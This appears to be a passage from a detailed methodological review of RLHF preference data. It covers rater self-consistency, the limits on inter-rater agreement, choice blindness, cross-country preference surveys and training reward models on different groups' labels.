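Differences in how people report feelings could carry over more directly to preference labels. In the study of emotional reactions in six countries, Germans chose "neutral" far more often than most others. People with a similar habit might choose "slightly better" where others choose "much better". Bai and colleagues excluded comparisons from HH-RLHF if the worker had expressed only the weakest available preference. In a multinational pool, that rule would remove more labels from groups that express themselves cautiously, even if they cared just as much about the answer. A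 developer can check for this by comparing how often each group uses each strength of preference and how many of its labels remain after filtering.

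## Experiments that ask the same rater twice

When two raters choose different responses, they may want different things, or one of them may have given an answer they wouldn't repeat. Measuring agreement between raters can't distinguish these explanations. To do that, a developer has to show raters the same pair again later and count how often they make the same choice. Few preference datasets include such repeats, so the evidence is limited, but it suggests that raters' inconsistency with their own earlier choices could account for much of the low agreement in preference data.

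### The ceiling on alpha

Suppose a rater has a settled preference between two responses but departs from it with probability e each time, because of a slip or a passing mood. The rater gives the same answer twice by following the preference both times or by departing from it both times:

retest agreement = (1 − e)² + e² = 1 − 2e(1 − e)

The calculation is the same if the second answer comes from another person with identical preferences and the same e. Two people of identical taste therefore agree with each other only as often as each agrees with themselves. With random names and no ties, alpha is about 2 × agreement − 1, so the highest alpha they can reach is

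ceiling = 2 × retest agreement − 1 = (1 − 2e)²

| Retest agreement | e | Ceiling on alpha |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.03 | 0.90 |
| 90% | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| 83% | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| 75% | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| 68% | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 60% | 0.28 | 0.20 |

Even raters with identical preferences would have to repeat their own choices 90% of the time to reach Krippendorff's threshold of 0.8. If retest agreement is 68%, the highest alpha to expect is 0.36. If retest agreement is 95%, the highest alpha to expect is 0.90, so an alpha of 0.36 means that raters have lasting differences. Dividing 0.36 by 0.90 gives 0.4, so two raters' settled preferences would match on about 70% of pairs.

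Asking raters the same question twice also helps interpret studies of their backgrounds. In the earlier example of a joke about religion, background contributed 0.01 to the variance of the labels and individual differences contributed 0.24. If raters changed their answer 10% of the time when asked again, 0.05 of that 0.24 would be inconsistency and 0.19 would be stable personal opinion.

### A three-day retest

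In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of AI responses to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. The model wrote one response with access to stored facts about the person and the other without it. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 pairs, or 68%.

Setting 2e(1 − e) equal to 0.32 gives e = 0.2, so two people with identical taste would have an alpha of only about 0.36. Most unfiltered coefficients for preference data lie between 0.25 and 0.55, so raters' inconsistency alone could produce some of them. The study can't test this directly, because each person judged responses to their own questions and nobody else rated the same pairs.

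Participants were more consistent when their preference was strong. They repeated 74% of the choices they first called "much better" and 59% of those they called "slightly better", which correspond to ceilings of 0.48 and 0.17. The researchers therefore tested their reward model only on pairs labeled "much better", where it predicted 72.8% of the choices. By the formula above, a perfect model of everyone's settled preferences would have predicted only about 85%.

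The estimate of 0.36 is very rough. With 75 comparisons, the 95% interval for retest agreement runs from about 57% to 78%, which puts the ceiling between 0.14 and 0.55. The true uncertainty is larger because the comparisons came from only ten people. Raters could also answer "about the same". If half of the 24 changed answers were moves to that option, then excluding them leaves 81% of choices repeated and a ceiling of 0.62.

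Raters who remember their first answers would look more consistent than they are. If participants remembered and repeated a quarter of their first answers, they agreed with themselves on only 57% of the other pairs, and the ceiling falls to 0.15. A three-day gap reduces this problem, but people may remember responses about their own lives unusually well. A real change of mind would have the opposite effect, because the formula would count it as an error.

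The formula also assumes that all raters are equally consistent. Suppose 36% of raters always answer according to their preferences and the other 64% always guess. Average retest agreement is still 68%, but two raters picked at random would have an alpha of only 0.13, so the ceiling is too high. It can also be too low. If all raters favour the left-hand response and the developer reverses the order for the retest, raters may agree with one another more than with their own earlier answers.

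Alpha can be low even when each rater is consistent. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two AI responses were on a five-point scale. When they saw a pair again after a substantial delay, with the order reversed, every new rating was within one point of the old one. Yet alpha between raters was only 0.33 for similarity of meaning and 0.61 for similarity of form. The raters seem to have had fairly stable but different ideas of what "similar" means. But staying within one point is a lenient test, since someone choosing ratings at random would pass it about half the time.

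### Four kinds of response

Ghafouri and colleagues studied why raters give inconsistent answers. They drew on survey research going back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who reported in 1964 that people asked the same political question months apart often gave essentially random answers. Many had no opinion but answered anyway. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguished four kinds of response and looked for them in PRISM, where participants scored chatbot replies on a 100-point scale. They found 44 cases in which the same person gave scores at least 15 points apart to identical replies from the same model to the same prompt.

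| Kind of response | What it reflects | Example of one person's scores | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | no preference, but the task requires an answer | 10, 50 and 100 for a standard greeting | 25 |
| Constructed preference | a judgement made on the spot from whatever stands out | 87 and 54 for a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 14 |
| Measurement artifact | a misunderstanding or careless reading | 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated the prompt | 4 |
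| Genuine preference | a real view, though not always a settled one | 63 and 85 for a reply agreeing with a political opinion | 1 |

They recommend that developers drop non-attitudes or give them less weight, improve the questions that lead people to construct preferences, and fix the task or screen raters when artifacts appear. Only genuine preferences are fully suitable for training.

The Bradley-Terry formula used in standard reward models already allows for inconsistency. If someone would choose reply A 75% of the time, the formula represents that weak preference as a small gap in scores. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that this works well for many constructed preferences. They object that the formula treats a person with a weak preference the same as a person with none, and that it can't detect when answers change because of something irrelevant, such as the wording of a question. The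 second problem is more serious for a reward model, because wording can push most raters in the same direction, while pure guesses mostly cancel out.

The 44 cases cannot show how common each kind of response is, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. Their broader estimate, that 20% of closely matched pairs in PRISM received conflicting scores, is also hard to interpret, because only 65 of the 136 conflicting pairs had identical replies, and people may have good reasons to score different replies differently. Some of the 44 cases may not be retests over time. One person scored identical replies to "Thank you, that sounds like very helpful advice." 100 and 50, but PRISM showed participants several replies at once, so both scores could come from the same moment.

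The researchers also classified the cases themselves by kind of response. They labelled all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes, and they take this as support for their categories. But they identified non-attitudes mainly by content about which nobody could plausibly have a preference, so the result partly follows from how they classified the cases. Only four of the 44 cases involved questions of value, where Ghafouri and colleagues think the problem matters most.

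### The same request in different words

In PluriHarms, the second dataset, 100 people rated how harmful prompts are on a scale from 0 to 100. Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared ratings of similar prompts. They judged three pairs of prompts to be equivalent requests in different words. When the same person rated both prompts in one of these pairs, the two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases.

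The pairs varied widely around that average. Only 5% of raters gave ratings more than 30 points apart to two harmless questions about executives at Goldman Sachs, compared with 22% for two questions about finding weaknesses in software and 24% for two requests to push a nuclear reactor past its safety limits.

The software and reactor pairs would affect a reward model differently. For the software questions, the average ratings were 48 and 49, so individual changes mostly cancelled out. For the reactor requests, the averages were 80 and 65. Raters on average judged the version about "ignoring alarms" more harmful than the one about "suppressing automatic shutdown mechanisms". Adding more raters would measure that 15-point gap more precisely but would not remove it.

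The gap is a mistake only if the requests really are equivalent. The lower-rated version asked how to "maximize reactor power output", which may sound less like sabotage. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and three pairs are too few to estimate how often wording affects ratings. The ratings also measure how harmful prompts are, not which responses raters prefer.

### Removing inconsistent raters

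Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering out inconsistent raters reversed the majority's harmful-or-not judgment on 18.6% of the PluriHarms prompts. To measure inconsistency, they grouped the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and divided the variation in each person's ratings within a theme by the variation in random sets of the same person's ratings. A ratio near 1 means the person's ratings varied as much within the theme as across unrelated prompts.

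This is much weaker evidence of inconsistency than a changed answer to the same question. A rater who carefully separates mild from severe privacy violations will have a high ratio without being inconsistent. The 18.6% may also overstate the effect of removing inconsistent raters. An appendix counts 17 reversals when only consistent raters remain and 11 when only inconsistent raters remain. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so the 18.6% appears to combine both counts. The first count alone would be about 11%.

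The more consistent half of raters rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half did. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the pooled labels towards permissiveness. Part of the gap could come from the scale, because prompts that nearly everyone rates close to 100 leave little room for variation. The researchers did not test whether filtering raters by consistency improves a reward model.

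Raters' demographic, ideological, psychological and behavioural variables explained little or none of the variation in the ratio, although 100 raters are too few to rule out small effects. A developer therefore can't avoid inconsistent raters by hiring from particular groups. As described earlier, the Group Association Index can make a careful group look like one with a distinctive view, but this is less of a concern if retest agreement is also similar across groups.

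### Choice blindness

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether raters notice when someone else changes their answer. In the original choice blindness experiments, published in 2005, people chose which of two photographed faces they found more attractive, and the experimenter secretly handed them the other photograph. Most didn't notice, and many gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made.

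Wu recruited 50 people online and gave each of them 20 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF. After some choices, participants saw one response, labeled as their choice, and had to explain why it was better. In four of the 20 trials, it was the response they had rejected. Participants failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the rejected response, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised its "specific and accurate information".

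Labelling software doesn't normally swap people's choices, so the 91% is not an error rate for preference labels. The page made swaps hard to detect, since it didn't show the other response or the letter the participant had picked. A participant who noticed something odd but said nothing counted as having missed the swap, and some explanations matched the response the participant had originally chosen. In all, 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps.

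The experiment does show that a written justification is poor evidence that a label records the rater's choice. Nvidia's raters wrote justifications for HelpSteer2-Preference, for example, but people can evidently write convincing justifications for a response they did not choose. The experiment also shows why a retest should hide earlier choices. Earlier research cited by Wu found that a swap can change later preferences, so a rater who saw a wrongly recorded choice might adopt it.

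Language models that act as judges have a similar weakness. Wu told 15 models that they had preferred the response they had rejected. Nine accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six did so 4% to 33% of the time. When Wu named their choice correctly but urged them to reconsider, the typical model changed its choice 91% of the time.

Wu randomly swapped some of the HH-RLHF labels before training to see how wrong labels affect a reward model. Swapping 10% lowered accuracy on the original test labels by only 0.9 percentage points. It took about 16% wrong labels to halve the average score gap between chosen and rejected responses for a small model, and 33% for a larger one. Random inconsistency could therefore weaken a reward model considerably before its accuracy falls much.

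Wu also reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs with the closest scores, which nearly destroyed what the models learned. Reversing the 30% with the largest gaps did much less damage. Wu considers this a warning about choice blindness, because judges were more likely to accept a swap when their preference was weak. But a rater who guesses on close pairs reverses only about half of them, at random. Reversing all of them teaches the model a consistent wrong pattern, so the experiment probably exaggerates the harm from ordinary guessing.

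### Changes in a rater's state

Inconsistency can also be systematic if working conditions affect raters in the same way. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that raters who spend hours on distressing material may come to prefer responses that offer immediate comfort. A rater who normally chooses practical advice for the bereaved user might choose a purely consoling reply late in a hard shift.

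They illustrate the effect with invented numbers. If raters make 20% of their choices under strain, and strain raises the chance of choosing the consoling reply by 15 percentage points, that reply's overall share rises by 3 points. A pair that would have split evenly then splits 53 to 47, and the consoling reply gains 0.12 in reward. With the weak penalty of λ = 0.1 used earlier, a chatbot that started with no preference between the two replies would give the consoling one 77% of the time.

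Hiring more raters under the same conditions would not remove the shift, and it would add less information than the number of labels suggests. If raters work in groups of 200 and answers within a group have a correlation of 0.1, then 1,000 labels carry about as much information as 48 independent ones.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk collected no data from raters. Their evidence that annotation work causes strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, and nobody has shown that such strain changes preference labels. They propose checking whether a rater's choices drift within a session or after many sensitive prompts. Their most direct prediction is that raters' preference for unconditional validation grows with exposure to distressing material, but testing it would require developers' private records.

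They also describe a pilot study that outsiders could run, measuring comforting language in the responses three versions of an open model give to 200 prompts. It is only a plan, and it would test the language measures, not whether raters' state caused any differences.

A developer could test more directly whether strain changes raters' choices by placing the same pairs at random points in their sessions, so that a change in the prompts isn't mistaken for a change in the raters. The analyst should compare how often raters choose the consoling reply early and late, because retest agreement alone doesn't show the direction of a change. Alpha could even rise if strain pushed everyone towards the same choice.

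### Adding repeats to a dataset

Repeating items takes fairly little extra labeling. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% of items for routine work, which adds 500 labels to a dataset of 10,000. For high-stakes work and datasets meant for wide use, they recommend repeating 20% to 30% after one or two weeks. If retest agreement is around 68%, 500 repeats are enough to estimate it to within about 4 percentage points and the ceiling on alpha to within about 0.08, provided many raters contribute.

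Ten repeated pairs per rater are enough to interpret the alpha of the whole pool, but too few to judge individual raters. A rater who repeats 80% of choices in the long run has about a one in eight chance of repeating six or fewer out of ten. Removing everyone below a cut-off would exclude some reliable people and penalise anyone who happened to receive many close pairs.

The repeated pairs should be a random sample, and the developer should reverse the order of the responses in half of them. If agreement is much lower on the reversed pairs, raters tend to favour one side of the screen. Repeats are especially useful for groups with few members, because retest agreement can be measured with only one rater. If the only devout rater and the only secular rater in a pool each repeat 90% of their choices but have an alpha of 0.2 with each other, inconsistency can't explain most of their disagreement.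 The developer would still need more raters to find out whether the difference is religious or personal.

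## Surveys of preferences for AI responses in several countries

To find out whether disagreement follows nationality or personal taste, researchers need many people in each country to judge the same responses. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India for *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. They then built the Community Alignment dataset with a separate group of 3,603 paid raters. In the survey, preferences differed greatly within every country and only slightly between countries, but both findings depend heavily on which responses people could choose from.

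### How people in five countries chose

The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each country to match the national population by age, gender, education and region. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as "Help me talk to my mom" or a request for a funny wedding toast, and picked one of four short responses, all written by the language model Llama 3.3 70B. One was the model's ordinary answer. The researchers hand-picked the other three from responses it had written to express different values. Two expressed opposite ends of a value scale and the third was balanced between them. Professional translators put everything into the local languages, and half of the Indian participants read Hindi and half English.

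For 70% of the prompts, the responses varied along one of two scales that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One scale runs from traditional values (religion, family ties and deference to authority) to secular-rational values (reason and individual autonomy). The other runs from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression values (tolerance, diversity and a say in decisions). The researchers scored each choice 0 for a traditional or survival response, 0.5 for a balanced one and 1 for a secular-rational or self-expression one, then averaged each person's scores on each scale.

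In all five countries, scores on Inglehart and Welzel's scales clustered around the middle but spread widely, with many people in each of the four combinations of values. The national distributions looked much alike. The scales did not explain differences between countries here, though they are known for separating countries. Zhang and colleagues suspect the everyday, non-political prompts are the reason.

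Some of the spread within countries may be noise. The main analysis leaves out every choice of the ordinary answer, which Americans picked 61% of the time. If the two scales had equal numbers of prompts, an American's position on each scale is based on only about three choices. People who picked at random among the three remaining responses would also cluster around the middle, and about 30% of them would score below 0.2 or above 0.8. Correlating each person's scores on two halves of the prompts would show how much of the spread is stable, but the researchers do not report such a check.

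### Nationality as the grouping variable

The clearest national difference is in how often participants picked the ordinary answer, a choice the main analysis omits. The share was 61% in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. Country still explains only about 3% of the variation in whether a person picked it, roughly as much as demographic traits explained for offensiveness labels. The cause is unclear. The ordinary answer usually leaned towards secular-rational or self-expression values, which may have appealed less in India. But random clicking would produce a share of 25%, so a low share could also come from less careful answering.

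Answers to direct questions about values distinguish countries much better. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on 500 people's answers to the Integrated Values Survey, which combines the World Values Survey with its European counterpart. The classifier identified which of five countries a person came from 89.4% of the time, against 20% by chance. The countries were India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe, only two of which were in Meta's survey.

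That accuracy comes partly from combining many answers. Suppose 60% of people in one country and 40% in another agree with a statement. One answer identifies the right country 60% of the time, while 40 unrelated answers of this kind together identify it about 90% of the time. Nationality can therefore be easy to recognise from a long questionnaire and still be of little use in predicting which chatbot response a person will choose.

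Grouping everyday preference labels only by nationality could hide the divisions that matter, as in the earlier example of two countries that each had devout and secular raters. It would be better to also compare raters by religion, age, education and politics within each country. *Whose Preferences?* (2024) reports that age, politics, education and LGBTQ+ identity all had significant effects on people's answers in a more contentious task, which was to compare how a content moderator should treat two sentences.

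People in the same country who prefer different responses may still find the same ones acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus* (2026), a Malaysian study, 20 participants judged which responses were acceptable, with three people per prompt. For 79% of the 107 prompts, a majority accepted more than one response. Many participants would presumably have accepted an answer that wasn't their favourite, which a forced choice doesn't record.

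### When the candidate responses are too alike

A lack of variety in responses can hide a difference between groups, as in the earlier example of a chatbot that rarely uses religious language. To see how varied real responses are, Zhang and colleagues gave their survey prompts to 21 language models and had another model, GPT-4o, judge where each response fell on the two scales. GPT-4o's judgments matched the researchers' hand labels 80% to 91% of the time.

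In English, nearly all the models' responses leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values. Only 41% of people scored at least as far in that direction as the lowest-scoring models. This tendency was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models' responses shifted towards traditional and survival values. Making the models choose words more randomly did not reliably widen the range of values.

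Preference datasets usually offer raters at most four responses. When a model wrote four responses independently, only 15% of the sets contained a traditional response and 30% a survival response, averaged across models. The researchers say that 60% to 80% of sets lacked such a response, but the averages imply 85% for traditional responses and 70% for survival ones.

Newer models' responses are similarly uniform. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, asked models for advice on personal dilemmas. Even on dilemmas that split people evenly, an average of at least 83% of responses from ten models from different families recommended the same action. So a developer can't assume that collecting candidate responses from several companies' models will provide the missing options.

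The effect on a cross-group check can be large. Suppose devout raters prefer a traditional response to any other, secular raters prefer the other response, and the two groups have the same preferences in all other pairs. All raters also make occasional random mistakes, which lower agreement within each group to 0.5. If one response in a set of four is traditional, half of the possible pairs include it.

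| Sets with one traditional response | Pairs that divide the groups | Cross-group agreement | Normalised cross-kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 15% | 7.5% | 0.43 | 0.85 |
| 60% | 30% | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The raters and their preferences are the same in every row. When none of the responses are traditional, the check shows no difference between the groups, and hiring more raters or repeating the questions would not change that. A developer should therefore count how many response pairs differ in a given value before concluding that two groups agree about it.

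### Negatively correlated sampling

Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to ask one model to write four responses at once that "represent diverse values", instead of sampling responses independently. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely. The instruction names no particular values, but it raised the share of sets with a traditional response from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival response from 30% to 53%.

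They then tested whether a model could learn a preference for each value from such sets. They took prompts from PRISM and produced three versions of the dataset: one with independent responses from a single model, one with PRISM's original responses from 21 models, and one with negatively correlated responses from a single model. GPT-4o supplied the labels by picking the response closest to a chosen value. The researchers trained Llama models on these labels, and GPT-4o judged how often a trained model expressed the value more strongly than the original model did. A win rate of 50% means that training had no effect. These are the results for the smaller model, which has 8 billion parameters, after fine-tuning and DPO:

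| Value to learn | Independent, one model | Independent, 21 models | Negatively correlated, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |

The researchers say that fine-tuning raised win rates overall from near chance to about 70–90%. For secular-rational values, however, the other fine-tuning runs with negatively correlated responses reached only 55% to 64%, perhaps because the original models already leaned toward those values. Placing ten example choices in the smaller model's prompt, without fine-tuning, gave a win rate of 43% for survival values, below the 49% it reached with PRISM's original responses.

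GPT-4o labelled every version of the data by the same rule, so careless or divided raters cannot explain why models learned so little from similar responses. The experiment shows that models can learn a preference for these values when responses are varied, but because it used no human preferences, it does not show that real raters' choices would express one. GPT-4o also scored the results, and it matched hand labels on PRISM responses only 86% of the time for the traditional scale and 78% for the survival scale.

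As with the extra pairs described earlier, a developer should report agreement on these deliberately varied responses separately from agreement on the chatbot's normal output.

### The Community Alignment dataset

The released dataset contains 233,319 comparisons, 66% of them not in English. In the first turn of each conversation, raters chose among three negatively correlated responses and one ordinary answer. In later turns, all four were negatively correlated. Raters were told to rely on their own opinions, and they explained 44% of their choices in writing.

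Unlike the survey participants, the raters were not nationally representative. The recruiting company struggled to keep people over 55, men made up 69% of the Indian raters, and every rater needed some English. The researchers therefore selected a subset of 2,215 raters that roughly matches each country's targets for age, gender and ethnicity, but not for education.

The dataset is useful for measuring agreement mainly because at least ten people judged the responses to 2,582 of the prompts, which gives more than 116,000 pairs of labels on shared items. It also records the raters' age, gender, education and politics. Zhang and colleagues do not report alpha or any other agreement coefficient, and nobody else appears to have published one for these data. With four randomly named options, alpha would be about (agreement − 0.25)/0.75, so raters who made the same choice 40% of the time would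 have an alpha of 0.2.

Comparing countries may be harder than comparing groups within them. The researchers had the shared prompts professionally translated into each language, but they do not describe translating the responses. If the model wrote new responses in each language, French and Brazilian raters never judged the same ones, so cross-kappa between them cannot be calculated. Raters in the United States and raters in India who worked in English would be the most promising pair to check.

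*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on whether individual raters have distinct and stable tastes. It fits a model with one part shared by all raters and another specific to each rater, using data from 200 raters who worked in English and had a median of 225 response pairs each. The shared part predicted 67% of new choices correctly, compared with 64% for an existing reward model. Adding the individual parts changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

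The method can find strong individual tastes. On artificial data with planted preferences, a rater's own fitted preferences predicted that rater's choices 40 percentage points better than another rater's did. Eldagla and colleagues caution that weaker tastes, or ones their model represents differently, could still exist. But if American and Indian raters had consistently favoured very different features, the model's individual parts should have picked up some of this. Much of the disagreement in these data may instead depend on the particular prompt, or come from raters who would choose differently if asked again.

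### What PRISM found about background

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) encouraged 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, to talk with language models about values and controversial subjects. The participants held 8,011 conversations in English with 21 models and rated the responses. Some gave identical replies very different scores.

Background somewhat influenced what people discussed. Women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men, and older people raised elections and travel more often than younger people. After accounting for the type of conversation, 11% of the estimated links between identity and topic were significant at the 1% level, compared with about 1% expected by chance. Kirk and colleagues also looked at near-identical prompts to separate differences in preference from differences in topic. For example,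 seven religious and seven non-religious people asked whether God exists, and individuals still differed in which responses they preferred. Groups this small show personal differences more clearly than religious ones.

The ranking of models also varied by region. One model ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than it did overall, and another ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. But the order of the top ten models also changed considerably in random samples of 100 people, so some of the regional differences could be sampling noise. The regional differences may not reflect values either, since response length, formatting and refusals also affected the scores.

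PRISM gives more direct evidence that the choice of raters affects how well a model suits other people. Kirk and colleagues simulated panels that each picked the model they rated highest, then measured how well that model suited the wider population. In the US sample, all-male panels tended to choose models that suited everyone else less well than representative panels' choices did. Panels of 100 white people did slightly better than representative panels for the population as a whole, but worse for non-white people. The most popular model was the top choice of only 45% of the Americans who saw it alongside up to three others.

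### Average choices across 550 raters

Taubenfeld and colleagues found almost no demographic differences in how 550 raters judged 2,262 dilemmas, such as whether a manager should admit to a worried team that they too fear layoffs. In each dilemma, one action expressed a trait (empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness or impulsiveness) and the other opposed it. Ten people judged each dilemma.

Raters from England and the United States both chose the assertive action 49% of the time and the empathetic action 42% of the time. The largest gap between the two countries was 4 percentage points, for emotion regulation. Men and women differed by at most 2 points. Age mattered slightly more for empathy. Raters aged 18 to 34 chose the empathetic action 47% of the time, compared with 41% for those aged 45 to 54.

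These averages are much weaker evidence of agreement than they may seem. Suppose devout raters choose the empathetic action in every dilemma about family and in none about work, while secular raters do the opposite. If the two topics are equally common, both groups choose empathy half the time, but they disagree on every dilemma, so cross-group agreement is −1.

Also, only about 7% of the judgements came from people outside England and the United States. Raters from two English-speaking countries may agree about when to be assertive, and the result is weak evidence about India or Brazil, or about religious responses to grief. A fairer comparison with the other studies would measure agreement within and between groups on each dilemma. All 23,000 judgements are public, so others could do this if the files identify the raters' backgrounds.

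## Models trained on one group's labels and audits of finished reward models

A survey can show that groups prefer different responses, but not whether a trained model reflects the difference. To test this, some researchers train separate models on labels from different groups and compare the results. Others examine a finished reward model to see whose opinions its scores resemble.

### Separate models for women's and men's ratings

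*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct training experiment. The researchers recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five responses on five measures (toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness), for 27,375 ratings in all. All the prompts concerned gender. A language model without safety training wrote the responses, and was sometimes told to answer as an empathetic person or as someone who believes in patriarchy. On average, 3.1 people rated each of the 1,761 responses.

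In a regression with rater effects, men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower than women's. For emotional awareness, the odds of a higher rating were 27% higher for conservatives than for liberals, and 44% higher for Black raters than for White raters. Country made no significant difference to any of the five ratings, so comparing only Americans with Germans would have missed these differences.

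Ali and colleagues then used DPO to train seven open models separately on each group's ratings. Each comparison used the same number of ratings from both groups. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored the outputs for toxicity from 0 to 1 and marked each as emotionally aware or not.

| Groups compared | Within-group alpha for toxicity | Quality trained and tested | Difference between the trained models |
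|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 0.38 and 0.38 | toxicity | 3.5 points less toxic with women's ratings |
| Liberals and conservatives | 0.39 and 0.33 | emotional awareness | 4.9 points higher with liberals' ratings |
| White and Black raters | 0.35 and 0.44 | emotional awareness | 4.6 points higher with White raters' ratings |

In every row, GPT-4o-mini gave the better score to the model trained on ratings from the group that judged responses more harshly. The differences are modest. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 24 points, about seven times the gap between the models trained on women's and men's ratings.

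The differences are statistically significant across the seven base models (p = 0.010 or less), but all seven were trained on labels from the same women and men. The test therefore doesn't account for how the result might change with other raters. A permutation test would account for this if it shuffled the raters' genders and retrained the models after each shuffle.

The outcome measure is also toxicity as scored by GPT-4o-mini, so it can't show whether women would prefer the model trained on women's ratings. To test that, new raters of both sexes would have to judge the outputs of both models. Wu and Bodhwani point out more generally that a model can respond to information about a group without representing the group faithfully.

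### What equal alphas missed

Only the first row of the table compares alpha and training on the same quality, and there alpha did not indicate that the models would differ. Women agreed with each other exactly as much as men did, yet models trained on the two groups' ratings were measurably different. The hate-speech study described earlier also found similar alphas in groups with different standards.

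Ali and colleagues do not report agreement between women and men. If men were simply a little more lenient about everything, that figure would hardly have shown it. On the regression's underlying scale, men's ratings were 0.2 lower than women's, while the random variation in a single rating has a standard deviation of about 1.8. Gender would then explain roughly 0.3% of the variation, and cross-group alpha would also be about 0.38, though a regression can still detect such a shift.

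Uniform leniency cancels out when responses are compared, so it shouldn't affect DPO. A difference between models trained on women's and men's ratings could instead arise because the two groups also ordered some responses differently. Others could check this by calculating cross-group agreement from the public data. Differences in strictness could also have affected how the researchers turned ratings into accepted and rejected responses. If they paired one person's rating of a response with another person's rating of the alternative, the response with the stricter rater would tend to be rejected.

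The gap between the alphas of White and Black raters probably means little. The 138 Black participants each rated five responses drawn at random, so only about 100 responses would have had two or more Black raters.

### Five ways to handle disagreement

Ali and colleagues also compared ways of handling disagreement between raters about the same response. The numbers of ratings are estimates based on the dataset's size and the share of responses on which raters disagreed.

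| Treatment | Ratings left for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | about 1,760 | −0.229 |
| Majority vote, with ties broken at random | about 1,760 | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | about 1,760 | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous responses | about 260 | −0.039 |

They conclude that disagreement carries useful information and that majority votes suppress minority views. The table is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because keeping every rating produced about 20 times as much training data as requiring unanimity. That difference in data could explain most of the gap between those two methods.

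Averaging and majority voting leave the same amount of data, so comparing them is fairer, and averaging did clearly better. But averaging doesn't preserve minority views either, since ratings of 1 and 5 become a 3. More likely, majority voting works badly with about three raters and a five-point scale. Three people often give three different ratings, and the random tie-break picks one of them. This would explain why majority voting did little better than using a single rater. There are good theoretical reasons to avoid majority votes, but testing them would require measuring how well each model suits the raters who were outvoted.

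Coarser scales also reduced the benefit of training. Toxicity fell by 0.242 with a five-point scale, 0.225 with three points and 0.198 with two. The two-point version left out neutral ratings, so the amount of data differed here too.

The experiment is also limited as evidence about reward models because people rated single responses instead of choosing between two, and because DPO produced no separate reward model whose scores the researchers could compare with each group's labels.

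### Preferences from Chinese, Arabic and Japanese speakers

Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025), in *CARE*, collected preferences from native speakers of Chinese, Arabic and Japanese. Their dataset has 3,490 questions on topics such as social norms, proverbs and everyday habits, with 31,700 responses, most of them from nine language models. The native speakers scored each response from 1 to 10 for how well it fitted their culture's expectations. For DPO, the researchers paired the highest-scoring response to each question with the lowest-scoring one.

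GPT-4o then compared the trained models' answers with reference answers written by people. The table shows its average scores before and after training.

| Base model | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | 6.49 → 6.90 | 5.33 → 5.84 | 5.09 → 5.28 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.28 → 7.61 | 4.61 → 5.06 | 3.78 → 3.97 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 3.78 → 4.88 | 3.30 → 3.86 | 2.63 → 3.11 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.53 → 3.61 | 2.11 → 2.38 | 2.34 → 2.35 |

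The largest gain was 29%, for Llama in Chinese. Guo and colleagues conclude that models need some knowledge of a culture before preference training can help. Mistral's results fit that conclusion, but Llama started almost as low in Chinese and improved the most.

General preference data often helped less, even when there was much more of it. For Gemma in Chinese, three general datasets lowered the score to between 6.1 and 6.4. The general datasets also had different questions, so the comparison doesn't prove that native raters made the difference. Isolating the raters' effect would require having outsiders judge the same responses and training a second model on their labels.

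Alpha within each culture was between 0.84 and 0.92, far above the figures for most preference datasets. Native speakers can be expected to know the answers to many of the questions, and the nine models varied greatly in ability, so good and bad responses were probably easy to tell apart. The rater pools were also tiny. Two Arabs rated the main Arabic data, and one more rated a sample to measure agreement. Their alpha of 0.86 can't show whether Moroccans and Iraqis would agree. In the earlier study of Arabic replies, which had raters from five countries, weighted kappa was 0.54, though many of its questions were more contentious.

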